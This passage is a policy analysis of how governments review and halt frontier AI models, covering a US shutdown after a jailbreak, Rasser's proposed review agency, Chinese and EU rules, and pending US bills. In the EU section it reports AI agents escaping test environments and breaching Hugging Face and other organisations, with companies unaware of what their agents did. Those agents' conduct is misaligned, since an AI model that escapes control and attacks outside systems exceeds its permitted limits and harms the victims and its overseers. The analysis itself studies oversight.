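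Anthropic also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It offered staff and computing power for government testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the method Amazon found would have scored very low on the first criterion. The promises could matter more than the classifier because they apply to future models, but Anthropic already worked with government testers and might have made some of these promises anyway.

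None of this clearly required a shutdown. Anthropic could probably have trained the classifier while Fable 5 was running, perhaps blocking more requests about security in the meantime. In that case, the shutdown prevented only the harm that attackers would have done during those 18 days. At the invented rate of $20 million of public benefit a day, it was worthwhile only if it averted more than $360 million of expected damage. The shutdown averted almost no damage if the jailbreak gave attackers only what older models already offered, but it might have averted much more than $360 million if the jailbreak could have led them to Mythos 5's full abilities.

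### Rasser's proposal

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, written in July, Martijn Rasser (2026) blames the lack of any trusted process between those two responses. He asks Congress to create an AI security review agency, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as its technical core, and to pass a separate law giving the government narrow emergency powers over models. He argues that officials without such powers use unsuitable tools even when they have an evaluator, and that without an evaluator their remedies don't match the facts.

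Under his plan, the agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside experts checking its findings. If a serious threat appeared later, the agency could start a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would test the evidence, and the agency would have to publish or deliver a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The remedy would depend on the danger, so the agency might require only a repair and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and might let a model that gave attackers moderate help stay available under conditions.

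This process would have been slower in June. If the agency had begun its emergency review on the evening of Jassy's call, it would have finished on Sunday 14 June, two days after the actual shutdown. Its written decision could have come as late as mid-July, so a full suspension might have lasted longer than 18 days. Three days is also too long if attackers are already using a jailbreak against a power grid. For such cases, the agency would need the authority to stop a model within hours and carry out the 72-hour review afterwards.

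The new agency would probably have chosen a milder remedy, which matters more than the extra two days. Rasser's example of a narrow jailbreak is close to what Anthropic said Amazon had found, and a repair with monitoring would have kept Fable 5 online. But the agency would have had to agree with Anthropic. The government's testers rejected the company's first fixes in June, and many of the same people would work for the new agency, so they might have ordered something stricter than a repair.

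Seventy-two hours would also have been enough to try Amazon's method on other models, since Anthropic had made a first comparison within hours. The agency would then have had to explain in writing why Fable 5 was dangerous and the others were not. The 30-day review before release seems less promising. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had all helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within days. Reviewing every model could also delay customers more than an occasional suspension would. If ten models a year each waited 30 days, the delays would total 300 days, unless reviewers worked while developers were finishing the models.

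### Capture and politics

Critics of such an agency expect that the industry would capture it or that whoever holds power would politicise it. Rasser replies that the existing system is already vulnerable to both. He argues that in June officials took one technology company's word over another's and relied on unverified corporate claims to decide what the public could use. Amazon is unlikely to have wanted to harm Anthropic, because it had invested at least $13 billion in the company. But nobody has named all the other companies that called officials, and some may have been competitors.

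This shows that capture can happen without an agency, but not that an agency would be any less captured. A permanent reviewer would deal with the same few developers every month, and those developers could shape its tests around what they already do well. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that such a process could end with only a few models getting through. Outside experts would help only if the developers did not choose or pay them.

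The White House's treatment of the existing testing centre makes the danger of politicisation easier to see. Rasser accepts that critics are right about the current centre, and wants to protect its successor with secure funding and fixed terms for its leaders. Fixed terms may not be enough, since President Trump has dismissed members of independent commissions who had similar protection.

His other safeguards would still work under a loyal director. An agency that has to publish its reasons and defend them in court will find it harder to punish one company for an ability that its rivals' models share. If orders lapse on a deadline, the government also has to act to keep a model off, whereas in June the models stayed off for as long as the government said nothing. Congress would have to bar the agency from reissuing an order on the same evidence, or officials could restart the deadline, as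 presidents have restarted the 60-day limit on wars.

The agency would also need to replace the export-control letter. In July, Kessler told the House committee that developers who ignored the path set out in Executive Order 14409 now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models, which amounts to de facto licensing. If Congress left those tools in place, an administration that disliked the agency's findings could send another letter.

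## China and the European Union: approval before release and powers after it

Officials used an export-control letter against Fable 5 partly because no federal law covered the release of AI models. China and the European Union both have rules on such releases. A Chinese company may not open a chatbot to the public until the country's internet regulator has accepted its application. In the EU, a company can release even its most powerful model without approval, but the European Commission can later demand documents, test the model, fine the company or have the model taken off the market.

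### What China requires before a public launch

In July 2023, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC) and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which AGORA reproduces in translation. The measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. They don't cover research or a company's use of a model that it doesn't offer to the public, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without approval.

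The measures regulate services, so a company that only publishes a model's weights may not need approval either, even though this is the one kind of release that nobody can undo. DeepSeek, whose chatbot is among the approved services, also lets anyone download its weights.

An AI service offered to the public needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. These criteria come from older internet rules and are broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot. The company applies through the local office of the CAC, and the national body makes the final decision. A company that only builds an application on a model that has already passed needs a simpler registration, which local offices handle without the national body, according to Digital Policy Alert. Either way, a live product must display its model's name and its filing or registration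 number.

The company first assesses itself against a technical standard. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translation of the 2024 version, covers the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination and breach of trade secrets. Testers must ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5 percent of a set it should answer. Officials then question the model themselves.

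The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history, so it can't avoid those subjects. But these tests measure what a model says, so they would not reveal whether it could break into a hardened web browser, as OpenAI's Astra did.

### How long Chinese companies have waited

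Baidu showed its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 168 days later. Alibaba showed Tongyi Qianwen on 11 April and opened it on 13 September, after 155 days. Invited users could try both in the meantime.

Most of that time passed before the approval process existed. The measures that created it took effect on 15 August, 152 days after Baidu's demonstration, so Baidu spent much of the spring and summer waiting for the government to finish writing the rules, while still improving the model. The wait probably lost Baidu few customers to rivals, because its Chinese competitors had to wait too and the leading American chatbots were not available in China. In the earlier break-even calculation, the loss from falling behind rivals is therefore close to zero for each company, although the public still went without the product.

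The number of approved services has since risen quickly. The regulator had accepted 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The total was 346 three months later, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The April 2026 totals below are the February totals plus the new approvals in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

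| End of month | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The regulator accepted about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 30 a month in early 2026. These published totals don't show how long applicants waited, because they leave out applications that are pending, rejected or withdrawn. In a steady queue, the average wait is the number of pending applications divided by the number finished each month. At 30 a month, 60 pending applications would mean an average wait of two months, and 180 would mean six.

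The 2023 measures set no deadline for a decision. A related rule on recommendation algorithms gives officials 30 working days to register a complete filing, but they can find the filing incomplete, and no rule treats their silence as approval. A Chinese developer therefore can't know in advance how long it will wait.

Still, China's regulator has accepted 868 services, so it has not used its power to stop the industry. Most of those services are far from the frontier, and a regulator can decide more quickly when it has a published standard to apply. An American official asked to approve a model like Mythos had no such standard.

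### What had changed in China by 2026

Enforcement has become stricter since the first approvals. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the regulator may take down services offered to the public that have not completed the filing, particularly those with many users or illegal content. App stores must check that a service complies before they list it, so private companies help enforce the rule.

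China has also added rules for AI companions that imitate people. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reported that the regulator was planning them in late 2025, and they took effect in July 2026. Chambers says that a companion service must now undergo a security assessment when it reaches certain thresholds, such as a million registered users. The assessment therefore depends on how widely people use a product, and happens when officials can look at its actual effects. The reasoning resembles the argument from drug trials that a product meant for more people should face a more demanding test.

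### What the EU requires before a launch

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that release general-purpose models but does not require them to get approval first. These companies must all keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Heavier duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. That threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ used in some American laws and bills.

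The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Companies usually know before training begins how much computing they will use, so the notice should arrive well before release. The company can argue in the notice that its model doesn't belong in the class, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*. Nothing requires the company to wait for a reply before it launches the model.

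The company must also evaluate the model before first putting it on the EU market, including by trying to make it misbehave. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the company can do this itself or use independent testers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the Act requires outside testing of very capable models. The two accounts may differ because of the voluntary code of practice, which asks its signatories to use independent evaluators in most cases. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not.

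After release, the company must keep assessing and reducing the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored them.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, test a model itself. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini will also carry out technical assessments when the office asks.

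*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. If the company refuses the request, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its yearly worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Anthropic's prospectus reported revenue of $16.8 billion for one quarter. At that pace, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

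The AI Office used its new powers within a month. On 29 August it sent two sets of binding questions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

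The AI agents that escaped from tests that summer were a harder case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission had its powers, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 6 November it asked more specific questions, such as how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the replies arrived on 24 November, more than four months after the Hugging Face attack.

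According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had sent incident reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. That weakens any system that relies on companies to report incidents, because they can't report what they haven't noticed.

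It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, so specialists doubt it applies here. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act would apply to a dangerous test only after the test had gone wrong. KultureGeek points to a broader argument that the duty to assess and reduce risks covers risks from a model's development.

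In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company. The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 about a day after the first warning, whereas the Commission spent months asking questions. The Commission's pace gives a company far more chance to explain itself, but it would help little if a model were causing damage every day.

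### Access to Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Claude Mythos 5 through negotiation, not through the AI Act. Anthropic offered access in late May 2026, after the EU lobbied for it. The company had told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. By then OpenAI had given the EU access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

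The two sides then argued for months about what kind of access ENISA would get, and the American export controls in June complicated the talks. On 10 September, more than three months after the offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) gives about the same delay, measured from the model's release to selected partners. Neither ENISA nor Britain's testers got access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

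This delay kept European officials waiting while selected companies used Mythos, but it did not hold up the model's release. The Commission's power to test models might not have helped much, because a company could argue that a model shared with a few partners is not on the EU market. A regulator that depends on a foreign company and a foreign government for access can't complete a review on its own schedule.

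### Late launches in Europe

Several well-known AI products reached the EU months after they appeared elsewhere, even though the Act doesn't require approval.

| Product | First public launch | EU launch | Days between | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 | Data protection |
| Meta AI | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 540 | Partly data protection |
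| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 | Competition law, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 | Unclear |

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they can't have required any of these delays. A company might have held a product back while it worked out what the coming law would mean, but other laws explain more of the delay. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about users' privacy. Meta paused its plans in June 2024, when the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. That request came almost nine months after Meta AI first appeared in the United States, so it can't account for the whole gap.

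Apple said that the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, might force it to open its devices to rivals in ways that would harm users' privacy. The Commission had applied the law to the software on iPhones and iPads but not on Macs, and Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in American English from October 2024, which supports the link to the law. Still, what the law required is hard to separate from what Apple chose, since Apple was fighting the law and gained from making it look burdensome. Sora arrived late in Britain as well as the EU, which makes a purely EU explanation less likely.

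The EU waits for Bard and Apple Intelligence were nearly as long as those for the first Chinese chatbots, and the wait for Meta AI was much longer. These are all cases of delay, so they are not a fair sample of EU releases. OpenAI's GPT-4 was available in the EU on its first day, whereas no general chatbot could open to the public in China without approval once the measures applied. Abolishing approval for models would not guarantee quick releases where privacy and competition laws are strict.

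### How the two systems compare

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a public release | The national regulator, after a local office | The developer |
| The clock | No deadline for a decision in the 2023 measures | Two weeks to notify, with no waiting period |
| If officials stay silent | The service stays closed | The model goes on sale |
| How a company can object | General administrative law | A right to be heard, then the EU's courts |
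| Political control | A Communist Party commission | The European Commission |

A shortage of testers would therefore delay companies' releases in China, while in the EU models would still go on sale and officials would find their flaws later or not at all.

Companies operating in the EU are much better protected against unfair decisions than companies in China. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes the Act's procedural rights, which come from the EU's general law on product safety. Under that law, officials must state their reasons and normally have to give a company at least ten working days to respond before they act, except in an emergency. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes in June. A Chinese company can ask for a review of many administrative decisions or sue over them, but it will need the same regulator's consent for its next product, so it has good reason to make the changes officials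 want instead.

Neither regulator is independent of political leaders. The CAC shares its staff with the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and its test questions put loyalty to the political system first. The CAC would find it hard to approve a useful model that embarrassed the leadership. The AI Office is part of a Commission department and answers to Virkkunen, who is also responsible for reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, so it has to consider American retaliation when it investigates American companies. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price.

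The EU could still move closer to approval before release. ITPro reports that Capgemini's work might lead to compulsory technical audits before companies deploy their most capable models in the EU. The EU would probably have to change the Act to require these audits, because a company that has done its own evaluation can now launch without waiting for the AI Office to check it.

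## Bills before the US Congress: which body would decide

Written rules give China's internet regulator and the European Commission powers over AI models, but no American body has a comparable statute. Since September 2025, members of Congress have proposed giving such powers to three different cabinet departments, a new board, a new agency and Congress itself. Anthropic has proposed letting a federal judge make the final decision. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several of the proposals in the table.

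| Proposal | Who would hold the power | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Test advanced models, with a ban on deployment by developers that refuse to cooperate |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Safety Board bill | A new board | Examine models 45 days before release |
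| Warner's SAFE AI Act | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Lead a process for testing and verifying models |
| Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, then a new agency | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until the agency exists |
| Jayapal's charter plan | Congress and a new charter authority | License companies, with federal approval of high-risk systems |
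| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Halt a model above a stated level of harm |

Senator Ted Cruz blocked the AI Safety Board bill in September 2026. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act shares its name with a House proposal, which two Democrats and a Republican announced on 19 November as an outline rather than a bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write security standards for organisations that use AI agents, so it covers how customers use a model after its release.

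### A duty to be tested

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The Energy Department, whose laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons, would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

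The bill requires developers to have their models tested, but the models do not have to pass. A company that cooperated fully could still launch a model after an alarming report from the department. The bill would therefore make the review under Executive Order 14409 compulsory without giving the reviewer a veto. The department would have about a year to recommend a permanent system of oversight, so the senators left a later Congress to settle who should decide.

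### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it on 23 July with four other sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It grew out of their June draft of a "Great American AI Act", which also covered workforce training and AI literacy (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

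The bill's duties increase with a developer's size. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

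The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the verifier judges whether that framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, for models used internally as well as those on sale. The verifier can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. At least every six months, it must send a report to the company and the department at the same time, so the company cannot get a bad finding softened before officials see it.

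The bill also sets the standard the verifier must apply. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This resembles the break-even calculation for a review, but it compares the model's total benefits with its total risk. A very useful model could therefore pass even if two more weeks of work would remove a danger. To catch that, the verifier would have to compare launching now with launching slightly later.

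Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for anyone to write perfect, permanent rules. He wants verifiers to compete and to be held accountable for real-world results. A verifier could adopt a better test next month without waiting for Congress to amend a statute. Under the bill, the department must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

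None of this requires the company to get approval before launching a model. If a verifier reported in January and July, the company could still launch a new model in March. The verifier must send an extra report within seven days of concluding that its last favourable finding no longer holds, but it has no power to delay a launch.

### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the commerce secretary could stop a model, and only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to be helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyber attack or serious crime, or escaping control.

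The secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full assessment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of fact and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state what would end it. The secretary could restrict particular users or uses instead of the whole model.

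The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. But the secretary could choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so the company could lose a model for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days.

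The secretary would also have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days. The committees could hold hearings, as they can after a cyber operation, but they would have no vote on whether the model stayed off.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems aimed at measures like the export-control letter of June 2026. It might not have stopped that letter, because it covers only actions based wholly or substantially on catastrophic risk. Officials could send the same letter again and say its purpose was to keep a model away from foreign rivals.

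An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded published weights.

Officials would hear about far more incidents than they could act on. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve no harm. For example, a company would have to report the theft of a model's weights, but the secretary could not suspend that model without finding a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. High thresholds make it harder for officials to punish a company over a trivial flaw, but they also leave officials without an emergency power over a flaw that would probably hurt 20 people.

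### Trahan's revisions

Trahan published a new summary of the bill on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revised version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

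The biggest change concerns state law. The July bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The November version would create what Trahan calls "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state could keep a rule stricter than the federal one, but not a weaker one. Trahan had not yet released the full text, so outsiders could not check who would judge which rule was stricter.

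### A judge, or something stronger

Anthropic's draft bill sets nearly the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge before a model could be stopped. According to Baker Botts, outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report within 72 hours any imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

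This protects a company from an official who acts on a phone call, which had just happened to Anthropic. But a judge would have to assess a technical claim quickly, possibly from classified evidence. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by leading developers has killed many people or done more than $1 billion of damage. The government could still use the power before any such harm occurred, because the test concerns a foreseeable risk, but it would have no past disaster to show the judge.

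Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed broader measures. In an outline on 30 November, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he called for independent safety testing and for government authority to block models deemed unsafe. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

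That waiting period would restrict a developer's internal use of its models, whereas most of the other proposals rely on reports. It could delay AI progress more than a wait before public release, because the developer could not use its best model to build the next one in the meantime. Amodei sees that as an advantage because he wants safety research to catch up. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, replied that slowing down was not enough.

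### Six questions for three proposals

The table compares the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the draft that Anthropic circulated before Amodei's outline.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Energy Department designs the tests | Congress sets the benchmark; Commerce writes the rules; verifiers choose methods | Congress sets the level of harm; developers write safety plans |
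| Who decides on release | The developer, if it has cooperated | The developer | The developer |
| Days allowed before release | No fixed number | None | None |
| If officials stay silent | The model goes out | The model goes out | The model goes out |
| Emergency stop | None | Commerce secretary, for up to 45 days at first | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Appeal | None specified | Hearing within the department, then a federal court | The judge rules before the model stops |

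Under all three bills, the developer would ordinarily decide whether to release a model. Congress would design the system and leave individual cases to officials, verifiers or judges.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan comes closest to an exception. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), and each charter would need renewal after ten years. A new authority would charter smaller companies, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Congress would therefore vote on companies, not their models. Since $1 billion is a low valuation for an AI company, Congress might face a long queue of start-ups, and a deadlock would shut out every applicant. Martijn Rasser's proposed review agency would also leave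 individual cases to specialists. Only Cullen O'Keefe's proposal, which concerns the government's own use of AI, would regularly have Congress vote on deployments.

### A flaw found ten days before launch

Suppose a very large developer plans to launch a model in ten days. An outside tester finds a jailbreak that seems to make the model help with attacks on power grids, but does not yet know how reliably it works or whether older models could give the same help.

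Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department might already be testing the model and could demand everything the company knew about the jailbreak. Launching would be illegal if the company withheld that information, but if it complied, it could launch on the planned day even if the department's scientists thought that reckless. To stop the launch, the department would have to persuade the company, or get another part of the government to use a different power.

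Under the FRONTIER Act, the result would depend on what the verifier concluded.

1. While the verifier merely suspects a problem, it has no duty to refer the case to the commerce secretary. Suppose it tests the jailbreak for four days and then decides that the risk is catastrophic and imminent. It has up to 72 more hours to make the referral, which could therefore arrive three days before launch.
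2. The secretary gives the company notice and a chance to fix the flaw. If the company fails, the secretary issues a provisional order the day before launch, and it takes effect as soon as the company receives it.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the company asks at once, it has a decision by day 30, and the provisional order lapses seven days later at the latest.
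4. Before the provisional order lapses, the secretary may replace it with a final one. The two together could keep the model off the market for 135 days without a renewal.
5. If the company repairs the flaw sooner, it can apply to have the order lifted. The secretary must answer within 14 days, so a repair on day five could end the suspension by day 19.

In the earlier invented example, each day without the model costs the public $20 million, so a full 45-day hold would cost $900 million. The hold would be worth that cost if it had more than a 1.8 percent chance of averting $50 billion of damage. The repair on day five would cut the cost to $380 million, but that saving depends on the secretary describing an acceptable fix in the order.

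The verifier might instead decide that the flaw was serious but not catastrophic. If it did so immediately, it would send its extra report no later than three days before launch. The company would have seven days to reply, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on the reply. The company would have to file both with the department within 21 days of receiving the report, a deadline that falls 18 days after launch. Officials would know about the flaw in time but could not use the emergency power to stop the model.

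Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the Commerce Department would then go to court. Judges can act within a day in an urgent case, so a ruling could come before the launch. But the department would need evidence to show a judge, and if it was still comparing the model with older ones on launch day, the model would go on sale.

The AI Safety Board would have had access to this model for 35 days by the time the tester found the jailbreak. The Board might have found it sooner, when fixing it would not have put the launch date at risk.

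### Too few people to do the testing

Every proposal depends on people who can find flaws in frontier models, and the government's testing centre is short of them. The FRONTIER Act would delay the duty to hire a verifier to avoid a bottleneck. Existing developers would have a year to comply after the department licensed the first verifier with capacity to take on a client. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so even if it licensed a verifier on the last of those days, the deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

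That protects companies from having to hire verifiers that don't exist, but it also means the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, and congressional auditors would report each year on whether there were enough of them. A shortage would do more harm under Jayapal's plan, which requires approval for high-risk systems.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

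The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. A new competitor could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and owe little more than public reports and prompt notice of incidents. This largely addresses an objection critics often make to AI regulation, that it protects established companies because a start-up can't easily afford lawyers, auditors and a verifier.

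The exemption creates a different problem because a company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending threshold. A company that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing could therefore use a dangerous model internally for years without an audit or a verifier. The framework behind Anthropic's draft would close this gap by covering companies with either high AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending.

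Under the FRONTIER Act, officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, and it fell below the thresholds, only Congress could bring it under the law. The same limit stops officials from gradually extending the law's burden to small companies.

### Would companies capture their verifiers?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would choose and pay its own verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest that auditors would have under the White House Accord. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from bond sellers and gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed.

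Under the bill, verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and the department could order a fresh assessment to check a suspicious finding. The department would also have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But the bill would protect even careless verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. People could sue only over death or serious injury that a verifier had caused by wilful misconduct. Insurers might refuse to insure verifiers without that protection, but it would leave the threat of losing a licence as the main deterrent to carelessness.

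Letting the department assign verifiers to companies would probably help more than any of these rules, because verifiers could no longer win clients by being lenient. It would also give more influence to officials, who may have political reasons to prefer a particular result. Reviewers of the July text were fairly positive about its audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the text the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement published by Capitol Releases, though she wanted further improvements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This omission matters for capture because an employee may be the first to notice that a company is misleading its verifier.

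### What would happen to state laws

The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a report by the time a model is released. It also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions. The FRONTIER Act would apply New York's 72-hour deadline nationwide and require developers to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

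The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists those three laws as ones the July bill would override. The bill itself is less clear, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new" obligations. A court might have to decide whether an existing California duty counts as new.

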